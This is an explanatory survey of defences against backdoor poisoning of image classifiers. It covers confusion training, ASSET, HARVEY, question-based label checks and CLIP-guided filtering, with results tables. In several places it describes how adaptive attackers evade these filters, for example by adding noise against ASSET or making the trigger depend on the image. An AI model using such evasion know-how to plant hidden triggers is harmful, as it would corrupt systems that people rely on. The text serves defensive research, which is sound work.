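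Their method again trains 100,000 networks on random halves of the suspect data. Most of these networks have probably learned the backdoor to some extent, but the method never asks whether a particular one has. It estimates how much each training image i raises or lowers the margin of each image z, as a weight w(z, i). Adding up the weights of the images in a network's half gives a prediction of that network's margin on z. For any group of images G, the strength of the feature they share is then approximately

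the average, over all z in G, of (the mean of w(z, i) for i in G − the mean of w(z, i) for i outside G)

A high value means the images in the group support one another's labels much more than other images do. If the trigger is stronger than every other feature shared by equally many images, and the weights are accurate enough, the group of the right size with the highest value is exactly the poisoned set.

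The defender does not know how large the group should be, and checking every possible group would take too long. Khaddaj and colleagues try several sizes, with 1,000 random starting groups for each. They swap images in and out of each group as long as this raises the group's strength. Each image's score depends on how often it ends up in a final group. They usually delete the 10% of images with the highest scores and train again.

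The table compares filters on four dirty-label and four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. It gives each retrained network's accuracy on test images with the trigger added. A network without a backdoor would classify about 86% of these images correctly.

| Attack | No filter | Spectral signatures | Incompatibility clustering | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label A | 19.9% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
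| Dirty-label B | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Dirty-label C | 49.6% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Dirty-label D | 10.7% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label A | 75.6% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label B | 41.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label C | 71.7% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| Clean-label D | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

Only the strongest-feature method worked well against all eight attacks, though incompatibility clustering did slightly better against six of them. The strongest-feature method required an enormous amount of training and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

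The assumption also failed at first for dirty-label attack B. That dataset contained so many poisoned images that every random half had plenty, and one more made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved the problem. But Khaddaj and colleagues could see that the method was failing because they knew which images were poisoned. A real defender would have to choose the subset size without that knowledge.

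### What a clean inspecting model could not solve

Khaddaj and colleagues point out that assumptions are needed, and using a clean model to inspect the data would not change that. Natural triggers, such as the tennis ball or the antlers that push CIFAR-10 classifiers towards "deer", come from data nobody has tampered with, so a model trained on clean data would learn them too.

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Their detector has to decide whether a dataset contains any poison, which a reliable filter would also reveal. They give it the whole dataset and exact knowledge of the distribution of clean data, which is more than any clean inspecting model could provide. If the number of possible examples is infinite, every such detector does no better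 than chance for some combination of clean data and attack. This can happen even when the clean and poisoned distributions hardly overlap.

If there are only finitely many possible examples, a large enough dataset would make detection possible, but no real dataset could be that large. A detector for images the size of CIFAR-10's would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images to be wrong at most 10% of the time, whatever the clean data and the attack.

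Pichler and colleagues illustrate the problem with a detector that measures every data point along one fixed line and checks whether the values have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the line can move the poisoned points without changing that distribution. In their example, half of the 150 points were poisoned and the poison changed the classifier's decision boundary, but the detector did not flag the data. The result rules out a detector that works against every attack, but not one that works against a known kind of attack.

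Later work on code models also finds no clear distinction between triggers and ordinary features. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) attributes the danger to a model's abnormally strong reliance on a feature, and acknowledges that a feature can carry both real information about the task and an accidental bias in the data. Huang and colleagues, for example, found an unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a public collection of captioned images from the web, and a popular open-source model had already learned it.

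## When ordinary training does not separate the poison, and how to train a model that does

Nobody deploys the inspecting model, so it does not have to be accurate. The defender can train it to make the poisoned examples as easy to find as possible, yet most filters train it as if it would be deployed. Qi and colleagues call this the post-hoc approach, because the defender lets the attack succeed and then looks for traces of it in the finished model. They recommend a proactive approach instead, in which the defender changes the training so that the model separates clean examples from poisoned ones.

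### Two optimisation problems

Let D be the suspect dataset and A the usual training procedure, so that A(D) is the ordinary, probably backdoored model. A filter reads some characteristic φ of each example from the model, such as its features or its predicted label. A decision rule ξ then turns φ into a verdict. The post-hoc defender's problem is to

choose ξ to maximise TPR(φ, A(D), ξ), subject to FPR(φ, A(D), ξ) ≤ ε

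TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and ε is the largest share of the clean data that the defender is willing to lose. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE differ mainly in ξ. The proactive defender also chooses the training procedure, here called B:

choose ξ and B to maximise TPR(φ, B(D), ξ), subject to FPR(φ, B(D), ξ) ≤ ε

The best solution to the second problem cannot be worse than the best solution to the first, because the defender can set B = A. Qi and colleagues count the loss function, the choice of network and any processing of the data before training as part of B.

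The inequality compares two ideal filters that nobody can compute, because the true positive rate depends on which examples are poisoned. A real method uses one B and one ξ chosen in advance, and that pair may do worse than a good rule applied to an ordinary model. The inequality also assumes that both filters use the same φ, so it does not apply when one uses features and the other uses predictions.

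### Where ordinary training falls short

Qi and colleagues plotted the features of the target class for an attack that blends a faint image into each picture. The poisoned images were harder to tell from the clean ones at 0.1% of the dataset than at 1%. At 0.3%, the separation also differed between CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

How well the poison separates also depends on the network. Against one of the attacks designed to blend in with the target class's features, a standard ResNet18 with 11.2 million parameters separated poisoned from clean data much better than a cut-down ResNet20 with 270,000. This comparison covers only one attack, and the two networks differ in depth as well as size, so it does not show that larger networks always separate poison better.

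The table gives the share of poisoned images that three post-hoc filters caught in Qi and colleagues' tests, averaged over three runs with ResNet18. Poison rates are shares of the whole dataset.

| Dataset and attack | Poison rate | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small patch | 0.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, blended image | 0.3% | 65.6% | 91.8% | 100% |
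| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 0.3% | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, blending in (A) | 0.3% | 0% | 1.1% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10, blending in (B) | 0.3% | 0% | 51.6% | 90.2% |
| GTSRB, small patch | 1% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 98.4% |
| GTSRB, warped image | 5% | 0% | 54.0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, blending in (A) | 0.3% | 0% | 64.7% | 0% |
| GTSRB, blending in (B) | 0.5% | 0% | 43.4% | 0% |

SPECTRE did well on CIFAR-10 but caught no poison in three of the four traffic-sign tests shown. Spectral signatures looks better on traffic signs mostly because it deleted so many images, including 18% to 50% of the clean ones, depending on the attack. Both filters also had an advantage, because Qi and colleagues set the number of deletions according to the true amount of poison.

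An average can hide how much a filter's results vary between runs. Activation clustering caught an average of 65.6% of the blended images over the three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.4 points. That would be consistent with two runs that caught about 98% and one that caught nothing.

### Confusion training

Qi and colleagues' own method, confusion training, ruins the model's ability to recognise clean images but leaves the backdoor in place. A backdoored model agrees with the wrong labels on the poisoned aeroplanes, which defeats cross-validation, but confusion training uses that agreement to find them. If the model can no longer recognise ordinary birds but still classifies a picture labelled "bird" as a bird, that picture is suspicious.

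The method needs a clean reference set, normally 2,000 images for CIFAR-10. It works as follows:

1. **Train an ordinary model on the suspect data.** The model learns to recognise birds and aeroplanes, and probably learns the backdoor as well.
2. **Confuse it.** Training continues for 6,000 steps, each with two batches of images. One batch comes from the suspect data and keeps its labels. The other comes from the clean set, and each of its images gets a random wrong label.
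3. **Shrink the pool.** The defender ranks the suspect images by their loss, which measures how badly the model fits their labels. Those with the lowest loss form a smaller pool, and the defender repeats the first two steps on it.
4. **Flag what still fits.** After six rounds, a statistical test picks out the classes in which the images that still fit their labels form a distinct group. In those classes, the filter flags every image whose label the model still predicts.

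The loss in the second step gives far more weight to the mislabelled images:

loss = (1/20) × loss on the suspect batch + (19/20) × loss on the mislabelled clean batch

The model therefore gets strong evidence against what it has learned about birds. The method draws new wrong labels at every step, because the model could memorise a fixed set, and never draws the correct label, which pushes accuracy on clean images below the 10% that random guessing would give. But the clean images do not contain the grey pixel, so the confusing batch does not contradict the link between the pixel and "bird".

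The clean images can start out unlabeled. The ordinary model from the first step can label them, because they contain no trigger.

Repeating the process concentrates the poison. A pool of 50,000 images shrinks to 25,000, then 10,000, 2,000, 1,000 and finally 500. If all 250 poisoned aeroplanes remain, their share rises from 0.5% to 50%, so each new model learns the backdoor better and the clean classes worse. The method ranks the whole dataset again in every round, so a poisoned image that drops out of the pool can return later.

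Confusion training only roughly doubles the computing time, because the later rounds train on much less data than the first. On one graphics card, it took 150 minutes for CIFAR-10, compared with 77 minutes for spectral signatures.

Qi and colleagues tested the method on eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB. It caught at least 94.2% of the poison in every case, including the attacks designed to blend in, and flagged at most 3.5% of the clean images. After retraining, no attack succeeded more than 3.7% of the time. The method also caught at least 99.8% of the poison in a malware detector's training data, which consisted of 600,000 feature vectors taken from Windows programs.

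Confusion training worked even better on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs. It caught at least 99.5% of the poison from three attacks and flagged only about 0.1% of the clean images. Qi and colleagues suggest that a larger and more difficult dataset is harder to memorise, so the model loses its fit to clean images more completely. A vision transformer with about 150 million parameters, trained on the data that ResNet18 had cleaned, reached nearly 81% accuracy, and none of the three attacks worked on it.

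The method depends on having enough clean images. With 250 instead of 2,000, it flagged up to 21.4% of the clean CIFAR-10 images, and its true positive rate against one of the attacks that blend in fell from 96.0% to 84.3%. The final models still had an accuracy above 91%, so losing a fifth of the data did limited harm. The method also depends on the network. It gave stable results with ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, probably because they are harder to train.

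Confusion training assumes that a model can still learn the trigger after it can no longer recognize the clean classes. An attacker could try to break this assumption by making the trigger's effect depend on what the picture shows. In one such attack, the trigger makes the model assign each image to the next class in the list. Confusion training caught 86.6% of the poison, and after retraining the attack succeeded 5.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues prove that the idea works for a linear model on simple artificial data, but they give no guarantee for neural networks.

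### ASSET

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) trains a model with two opposing objectives. The first weakens the model's response to a small set of clean images, and the second strengthens its response to the suspect data. The two roughly cancel out for the clean images in the suspect data, because these resemble the clean set, but only the second acts on the poisoned images.

To measure how strongly the model responds to an image x, ASSET looks at the scores f₁(x), …, f_k(x) that the model computes for the k classes before converting them into probabilities. If f̄(x) is their average, the measure is their variance:

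V(x) = (1/k) × the sum over all classes i of (fᵢ(x) − f̄(x))²

V is zero when the model has no preference between the classes. Training aims to minimise

(average V over the clean set) − (average V over the suspect data)

Neither term needs labels. When the suspect data have labels, Pan and colleagues replace V in the second term with the ordinary classification loss, which works faster. The method alternates between a step that lowers the first term and a step that raises the second.

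The simple version fails when poison is rare. At a rate of 0.5%, a batch of 100 suspect images contains an average of 0.5 poisoned images, so the second objective acts almost entirely on clean images. It also fails when the model learns the trigger slowly. Training must then run so long that the model memorises which images belong to which set and responds strongly to everything in the suspect data.

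ASSET deals with both problems by first concentrating the poison within each batch. It runs the batch through an ordinary model trained on the suspect data, then gives that model's outputs to a very small network trained to answer 0 for images from the clean set and 1 for suspect images. Clean images in the suspect data resemble the clean set but have the opposite label, so the small network is most confident about the poisoned images. ASSET then applies its second objective only to the images about which this network is most confident. Like confusion training, ASSET therefore still starts from an ordinary backdoored model.

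The method can set its final cut-off without an estimate of the amount of poison, provided that at most half of the data are poisoned. It sets aside the half with the highest loss, fits a bell curve to the losses of the rest, and flags every image whose loss would be extremely unlikely under that curve.

Pan and colleagues tested 56 attack settings across three ways of training. In ordinary supervised learning, a network starts from random weights and trains on labelled images. In self-supervised learning, an encoder first learns from unlabelled images, some of them poisoned, and a last layer then trains on a small labelled set. In transfer learning, the defender adapts an existing model to a poisoned dataset. The table shows average true positive rates from the main CIFAR-10 tests. Each method that could use clean images had 1,000 of them.

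| Way of training | Attacks | ASSET | Confusion training | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 7 | 95.8% | 83.5% | 51.9% | 48.9% |
| Self-supervised | 3 | 95.0% | needs labels | 0.6% | 17.8% |
| Transfer | 4 | 97.2% | 63.8% | 46.7% | 30.3% |

In supervised learning, the difference between ASSET and confusion training came almost entirely from one clean-label attack with 25 poisoned images. Confusion training caught none of them, and the attack succeeded every time after retraining. ASSET caught 23, which reduced the success rate to 9.7%. Pan and colleagues explain that this trigger is closely linked to the target class's natural features, so making the model forget the class also makes it forget the trigger. This violates confusion training's central assumption.

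Two of the three attacks on self-supervised learning hardly worked even without a filter, which makes the results there less impressive. The third succeeded 81.4% of the time without a filter and 2.5% of the time after ASSET. In transfer learning, one attack still succeeded 16.2% of the time after filtering. Confusion training missed all the poison in that attack, where only the last layer of the model was retrained. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) found that neither method caught enough poison when the encoder was frozen.

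An attacker who knows every detail of ASSET, including its networks and its clean set, can add noise to the poisoned images to hide them. In Pan and colleagues' tests, this noise reduced the share of the poison that ASSET caught to 36% for one attack and 61% for another. The second attack still succeeded 58% of the time after filtering. The noise also weakened several of the backdoors. When the attackers did not know which network the defender would use, ASSET caught at least 83% of the poison.

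### Too little poison, and too much

Pan and colleagues also varied the poison rate. The table shows how many poisoned images each filter left in CIFAR-10 when the trigger was a blended image.

| Poison rate | Poisoned images | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Confusion training | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 25 | 25 | 25 | 2 | 4 |
| 1% | 500 | 86 | 44 | 16 | 2 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 6 | 5 | 33 | 0 |
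| 20% | 10,000 | 226 | 27 | 3,659 | 13 |
| 50% | 25,000 | 9,568 | 1,023 | 25,000 | 8 |

In these tests, attacks succeeded over 30% of the time when more than 30 poisoned images remained. With 25 poisoned images, the two proactive filters found most of them, while the two post-hoc filters found none. At a 50% poison rate, confusion training missed every poisoned image and did far worse than SPECTRE. The inequality between the ideal filters does not rule this out. Pan and colleagues suspect that confusion training's settings suit only low poison rates.

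ASSET did much worse when Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested it on CIFAR-10 at poison rates of 5% and 10%, in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*. It caught 20% of the poison on average and flagged 35% of the clean images. Against a simple patch it caught only 3%, compared with 99.5% in Pan and colleagues' test. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the network they chose may explain the poor results. But they also gave ASSET only 100 clean images instead of 1,000, so the two tests do not show which change mattered.

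In the same tests, activation clustering caught 7% of the poison and spectral signatures caught 11%, but these figures depend as much on the methods' cut-offs as on the features. At a 10% poisoning rate, CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 poisoned images, about as many as the clean images in the target class, so there is no unusually small cluster for a rule to detect. Spectral signatures flagged only about 1,420 images in several of the tests, so it could not have caught more than 28% of the poison there, however well the features separated it.

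Yuan and colleagues' own filter did better without special training. It uses an ordinary backdoored model, but with gradients instead of features. For each image, it calculates the gradient, which is how small changes in the features would affect the score for the image's label, and compares the gradient's direction with that of a known clean image. On average it caught 96.7% of the poison and flagged 0.2% of the clean images. A defender can therefore sometimes gain as much by changing φ as by changing the training. However, Yang and colleagues later found that this filter caught an average of only 71% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and 43% on CIFAR-100.

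Confusion training also did worse in Yang and colleagues' tests. With 30 clean images per class, it caught no poison in 6 of 30 settings. One of the six was an attack from the blending-in group on CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues had caught 92.7% of the poison from the same attack, at a lower poison rate and with slightly fewer clean images. Results for proactive filters seem to depend heavily on training details that are easy to get wrong.

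### Learning the attack on purpose

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) take the proactive idea further by trying to train a model that learns the backdoor and almost nothing else. Their method, HARVEY, needs no clean images. It builds on the observation that networks usually learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones.

HARVEY measures how well a model has learned an example by the probability p that it gives to the example's own label:

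loss = C × (1 − p), where C is a constant

The defender first trains an ordinary model for a short time and treats the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as suspect. A new model then starts from random weights. In each round, it trains on the suspect examples and unlearns the others, meaning that training raises its loss on them. The method uses this model to split the dataset again, at a loss of C/2, and trains on the half of the new suspect group with the lowest loss. The split stabilizes after about ten rounds.

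By then the model is so biased towards the backdoor that it also gives the attacker's label to most clean images of the target class. Deleting everything it fits would remove much of that class. HARVEY therefore recovers the clean images using the model from the first round, which still responds differently to real birds and triggered aeroplanes.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested six attacks, mostly at a poison rate of 10%. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, the method caught 99.7% of the poison on average, and the attack success rate after retraining was below 2% in every case. About a third of the deleted images were clean. With 5,000 poisoned images, that is roughly 2,600 clean ones, or nearly 6% of the clean data, but accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The whole process took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training.

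Network size made little difference to HARVEY. With a much smaller network, it still caught 99.7% of the poison, while an earlier method based on recognising the clean examples fell from 85% to 39%. A small network can learn one trigger even though it may not be able to learn all ten classes well. This contrasts with the ResNet20 result, where a small network trained in the ordinary way separated the poison badly. However, the two comparisons used different attacks, and HARVEY's main tests included no attacks designed to blend in.

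The assumption that poison is easy to learn can also fail. Pan and colleagues tested an older filter that flags the examples whose loss falls fastest early in training, and it caught none of the 25 poisoned images in the difficult clean-label attack. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the same filter caught 90% of poisoned images when the trigger was a simple patch, but only 0.2% when the trigger changed from image to image. HARVEY caught all the poison from the changing-trigger attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, so repeated learning and unlearning can work even when the initial separation is poor.

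It is less clear whether this works at low poison rates. With 250 poisoned aeroplanes among 50,000 images, at least 99% of the first suspect half would be clean, so the model would begin by learning mostly easy, ordinary pictures.

A defender can also keep the same filter and change how the model is trained. Yang and colleagues tested Beatrix, a filter that looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's features, after ordinary training and after sharpness-aware training. Sharpness-aware training searches for weights that still work well after small changes, and it can strengthen the features associated with a backdoor. On CIFAR-100, it raised Beatrix's average true positive rate from 37% to 69% and its false positive rate from 4% to 5%. But on CIFAR-10, the share of blended-image poison that Beatrix caught fell from 96% to 73%.

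## Using a separate pretrained model to inspect the data

Confusion training and HARVEY both train on the suspect data with the attacker's labels in place, so the attacker still influences the inspecting model. A defender can weaken that influence by using a model that somebody else trained on other data, or by training on the suspect images with their labels removed. Such models have three different uses:

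- an outlier search, in which the defender runs an ordinary feature filter but takes the features from the outside model
- a label check, in which the defender compares each image's label with the outside model's prediction
- label-free training, in which the defender trains an encoder on the suspect images alone and brings in the labels only afterwards

An outlier search can find mislabelled aeroplanes even if the features ignore the grey pixel, but it can only find real birds with the pixel added if the pixel changes the features. In the best-known outlier search with CLIP, Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that poisoned examples have much sparser neighbourhoods in CLIP's features than clean ones, and used this to clean a dataset of millions of captioned images in 15 minutes on four graphics cards. But the CLIP models they examined had learned the trigger by training on the poisoned data,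 so the study does not test whether a trigger would change an outside model's features.

A label check works best when the outside model ignores the trigger, because its prediction then still contradicts the wrong label. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, describe a public model trained on images and text as "blind to local triggers" and count this as a strength. However, ignoring triggers is a weakness when the model is used to find clean-label poison by searching for outliers.

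### Checking labels with questions

*VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) checks labels by asking questions about the images. For each class, a language model writes several yes-or-no questions. For the label "airplane", one question asks whether the object in the image is designed for flying. A second model, which accepts both images and text, answers these questions for every image with that label, along with two general ones, such as a request for a short description. An image's score is the share of answers that fit its label, and the filter deletes images that score below one half. For example, if only one of six answers about a triggered aeroplane labelled "bird" fit a bird, the image would score 1/6, or about 0.17, and the filter would delete it.

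The table compares this method with confusion training, using results averaged over six dirty-label attacks that poisoned 9% to 10% of each dataset. Confusion training also had a clean reference set equal in size to 4% of the data.

| Dataset | Questions: true positives | Questions: false positives | Confusion training: true positives | Confusion training: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 2.8% | 97.9% | 0.5% |
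| 100 ImageNet classes | 99.9% | 1.6% | 80.7% | 0.4% |
| Ten dog breeds | 98.7% | 4.1% | 63.2% | 0.7% |

On each dataset, the false positive rate was exactly the same for all six attacks. The method checks each image separately and never trains on the suspect data, so whether it flags a clean image cannot depend on what the attacker did to other images. For the same reason, the results barely changed when Zhu and colleagues reduced the poison on CIFAR-10 to 0.9% of the dataset. For dirty-label attacks, using outside models removes the circularity completely, provided that those models are clean.

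The higher true positive rate on CIFAR-10 made little practical difference. After retraining, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 2.0% for confusion training. Asking the questions also takes a lot of computation. Six questions per image means 300,000 answers for CIFAR-10, and the language model must then judge the 100,000 answers to general questions.

A label check cannot distinguish poisoned images from accidentally mislabelled ones. When Zhu and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 images wrong labels but no triggers, the method flagged about 99% of those images. In a second dataset, 9% of the images were poisoned and another 10% were accidentally mislabelled. The method caught 99.4% of these bad images, while confusion training caught 47.3%. Poisoned images made up about 47% of the bad images, so confusion training had probably found nearly all the poisoned images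 and missed nearly all the accidentally mislabelled ones.

Removing both mislabelled and poisoned images suits someone who only wants a cleaner dataset, but someone who wants to know whether an attack took place, or which supplier to stop using, learns little from a long list of wrong labels. Even if the dataset had no labelling mistakes, a false positive rate of 2.75% on a dataset with 250 poisoned aeroplanes would put about 1,370 clean images on the list.

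Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unsuitable for clean-label attacks. Abbasi and colleagues recommend combining label checks with robust training and inspection of the finished model.

### CLIP-guided defence: two scores for every image

The defence in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) deals with clean-label attacks by adding a suspect model to the label check. The defender first trains an ordinary classifier on the suspect data and saves a copy early in training, after five passes.

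CLIP can classify images without any training on the dataset. It converts a picture into one vector and the name of each class into another, then compares them. The closer the picture's vector is to the vector for "truck", the higher the probability for "truck". The first score for an image x with label y is

S_CLIP = −log p_CLIP(y | x)

Here p_CLIP(y | x) is the probability that CLIP gives to the label in the dataset, and the logarithm is the natural one. A high score means that the label does not seem to fit. The second score has the same form but uses the early copy of the suspect model:

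S_model = −log p_model(y | x)

Low values of this score are suspicious. Like HARVEY, the method relies on networks learning poisoned examples quickly. After five passes, the model may already be unusually confident about them.

Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to a picture of a cat and labels it "truck". If CLIP gives "truck" a probability of 0.01, the first score is −log 0.01, or about 4.6. A clear, correctly labelled picture of a truck might get a probability of 0.9 and a score of about 0.1. These numbers and the others below are invented to show how the two scores work together.

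| Image labelled "truck" | CLIP's probability | S_CLIP | Suspect model's probability | S_model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with trigger | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Truck with trigger | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary truck | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Blurred truck | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 1.2 |

The cat looks suspicious on both scores. The truck with the trigger, a clean-label example, looks suspicious only on the second. The blurred truck is harmless, but its first score is almost as high as the cat's.

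### Splitting the data and repairing the model

The method ranks all the images on each score and uses the ranks instead of the raw values, because typical scores differ between datasets. It then forms two groups:

- The triggered group contains every image in the top 10% for S_CLIP or the bottom 10% for S_model.
- The clean group contains every image outside both the top 20% for S_CLIP and the bottom 20% for S_model.

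Images that fall in neither group are left out of the later steps. In a dataset of 50,000 images, the triggered group has between 5,000 and 10,000, depending on how much the two lists overlap. The clean group usually contains about 70% of the data.

These sizes do not depend on the amount of poison. With 250 poisoned aeroplanes, at least 4,750 images in the triggered group would be clean, and even a dataset with no poison would have a triggered group. The clean group always holds at least 60% of the data, so it must contain some poison if more than 40% of the dataset is poisoned. The published tests on CIFAR-10 poisoned up to 10% of the dataset.

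Most filters would now delete the triggered group and train a new model. CLIP-guided defence instead repairs the backdoored model that the defender already has, by training it further with three losses:

total loss = relearning + 0.025 × unlearning + 0.0005 × distillation

Relearning is the ordinary classification loss on the clean group, which keeps the model accurate. Unlearning is the same loss on the triggered group with its sign reversed, so it makes the model less likely to predict "truck" for the triggered cat. It gives no indication of what the model should predict instead. Distillation fills that gap by moving the model's probabilities for the triggered group towards CLIP's. For each image, it adds up over all classes

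p_CLIP × log(p_CLIP / p_model)

which is zero only when the two models give the same probabilities. For the triggered cat, CLIP's highest probability should be for "cat".

The repair needs all three losses, which are relearning, unlearning and distillation. On average over the attacks on CIFAR-10, relearning alone left an attack success rate of 86.3%, because the model started with a working backdoor and the clean group had no examples that would train it out. Adding unlearning reduced the rate to 53.5%, adding distillation instead reduced it to 13.5%, and using all three losses reduced it to 0.1%. Distillation alone left the model with an accuracy of only 34.1%.

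CLIP therefore helps train the final model as well as inspect the data, and a low final attack success rate does not show that the split caught all the poison. In one test, the attackers used a clean-label trigger at half strength and hid random parts of it in the training images. The split left many of the poisoned images out of the triggered group, yet the attack succeeded only 2.4% of the time after the repair. The missed images carried only weak traces of the trigger.

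### What the combination achieves

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense* tests eleven attacks on CIFAR-10. Clean-label attacks poisoned half of the target class, and the others poisoned 5% of the dataset. The defence cut the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 0.2%, and no attack succeeded more than 0.7% of the time. The best of eight other defences left an average success rate of 20.3%. Accuracy on clean images rose from 91.7% to 93.2%.

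The average attack success rate was also at most 1% on CIFAR-100, traffic signs and a subset of ImageNet. Clean-label attacks remained the hardest. They succeeded 2.8% of the time on traffic signs, where the repair also reduced accuracy from 98.4% to 94.7%.

The split takes 60 seconds and the repair takes 98, under three minutes in total. Including the 997 seconds needed to train the suspect model, the whole process takes about 19 minutes, only 16% longer than training without a defence.

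The next table shows how often attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded after the repair when the split used one score or both. The last column covers clean-image attacks, which change only the labels, so that something already present in some pictures becomes the trigger.

| Scores used for the split | Fixed triggers | Changing triggers | Clean-label | Clean-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 0.6% | 4.7% | 46.4% | 3.6% |
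| Suspect model only | 1.0% | 57.7% | 1.3% | 38.7% |
| Both | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

CLIP can detect mislabelled poison regardless of what the trigger looks like. The defence also uses the suspect model to detect poison that the model learned unusually quickly, whether or not the label is correct. Clean-label poison is correctly labelled, so detecting it still depends on a model that has learned the trigger, as it does with older filters. Correctly labelled poison that the suspect model learned slowly could escape both scores.

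The method has a mathematical guarantee, but only for an idealised version. The guarantee assumes that each score comes from a model chosen independently of the images being scored, whereas the real suspect model was trained on those images. It also assumes that the defender flags exactly as many images as the attacker poisoned, which would require knowing the poison rate.

The clean group can also replace a clean reference set. Four older defences repair a backdoored model using trusted images, normally 5% of the training data. Each was tested against eleven attacks. They reduced the attack success rate to 20% or less in 23 of the 44 cases with trusted images, and in 35 with the clean group. The clean group was much larger, which probably made up for any poison left in it.

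### When CLIP does not know the subject

A label check needs a model that can recognise what the pictures show. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense* tests how good that model must be by adding random noise to CLIP's outputs. The defence still held every attack's success rate to 5% or less when CLIP's accuracy had fallen to 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet and to 11.6% on CIFAR-100. The repaired model lost some accuracy as CLIP got worse.

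The weakened CLIP's 7.5% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was fifteen times that of random guessing, which would be right 0.5% of the time across the 200 classes. When it was wrong, it tended to choose a class similar to the right one. The label check can work even if CLIP doesn't give "cat" the highest probability, as long as it gives "truck" a lower probability for most triggered cats than it gives to the labels of most clean images.

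The defence did worse when CLIP was inherently poor at classifying the images than when noise was added. CLIP was only 13.4% accurate on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits. That is higher than 7.5%, but SVHN has only ten classes, so CLIP was barely better than guessing. One of the three attacks tested on SVHN, which subtly reduces the number of colours in an image, still succeeded every time after the defence. The other two succeeded at most 8.6% of the time, because the suspect model's score was enough to identify the poison without CLIP. Using a different version of CLIP reduced the colour-reduction attack's success rate to 2.6%.

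SVHN was the only complete failure among 17 datasets, each tested with three attacks. On traffic signs, CLIP's accuracy was only 32.6%, compared with 98.5% for a network trained on the task, yet none of the three attacks succeeded more than 0.7% of the time. Some results were worse than on CIFAR-10. On a collection of cat and dog breeds, for example, the colour attack succeeded 12.4% of the time, even though CLIP's accuracy was 87.3%.

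For a specialised subject, the defender can look for a model trained on that subject. A version of CLIP trained on medical literature was 62.7% accurate on a two-class set of tissue images, where guessing would give 50%. The defence reduced the attack success rate on those images to 6.1%. If the only labelled images are the suspect ones, the defender cannot check such a model's accuracy directly, although a modest share of wrong labels would not much distort an estimate made from them.

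The class names must also mean something to the model. "Truck" and "bird" are common words in captions, but a warehouse's part numbers or a company's customer names are not. CLIP cannot process the malware data that confusion training cleaned at all, because the examples are lists of numbers.

Xu and colleagues offer a partial remedy with PRISM, a system that checks a deployed model's predictions as new images arrive. It compares each image with each class's name and prototype, which is the average feature vector of earlier images the system accepted as belonging to that class. The prototypes let a general model adapt to an unfamiliar kind of image. PRISM does not clean training data, and adapting it to do so would be risky because the prototypes would have to come from the suspect images, and a heavily poisoned class could have a prototype that partly represents the poison.

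Few papers use vision-language models to protect a classifier during training. In their 2026 review of earlier research, Xu and colleagues name only two, both from 2025, and omit the question-based method from 2023.

### Training on the images without their labels

Label-free training needs neither an outside model nor meaningful class names. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) start from the idea that ordinary training creates the backdoor by learning features and labels together, because the shared label "bird" rewards the network for giving all the triggered aeroplanes similar features. They therefore train the encoder first, without labels.

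Their encoder learns with a method called SimCLR. For each picture, SimCLR makes two distorted versions, using random crops, flips, colour changes and blurring. The encoder then learns to give the two versions similar features, and to give versions of different pictures different ones. For versions i and j of the same picture, the loss is

−log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / (the sum of exp(s(i, k)/τ) over all versions k other than i) ]

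where s measures how closely two feature vectors point in the same direction, and τ is a constant. In a batch of 512 pictures, each version has one partner and 1,022 others to be distinguished from.

For two reasons, this should prevent the encoder from learning the trigger. First, training without labels doesn't reward the encoder for grouping the triggered aeroplanes together. They are different pictures, so the loss pushes their features apart even though they share a grey pixel. Second, the distortions make the pixel an unreliable cue. A crop may remove it from one version but not the other. A feature that depends on the pixel would then make the two versions less alike and increase the loss. The shape of the aeroplane is more likely to survive in both. The second reason is weaker for triggers that cover the whole image.

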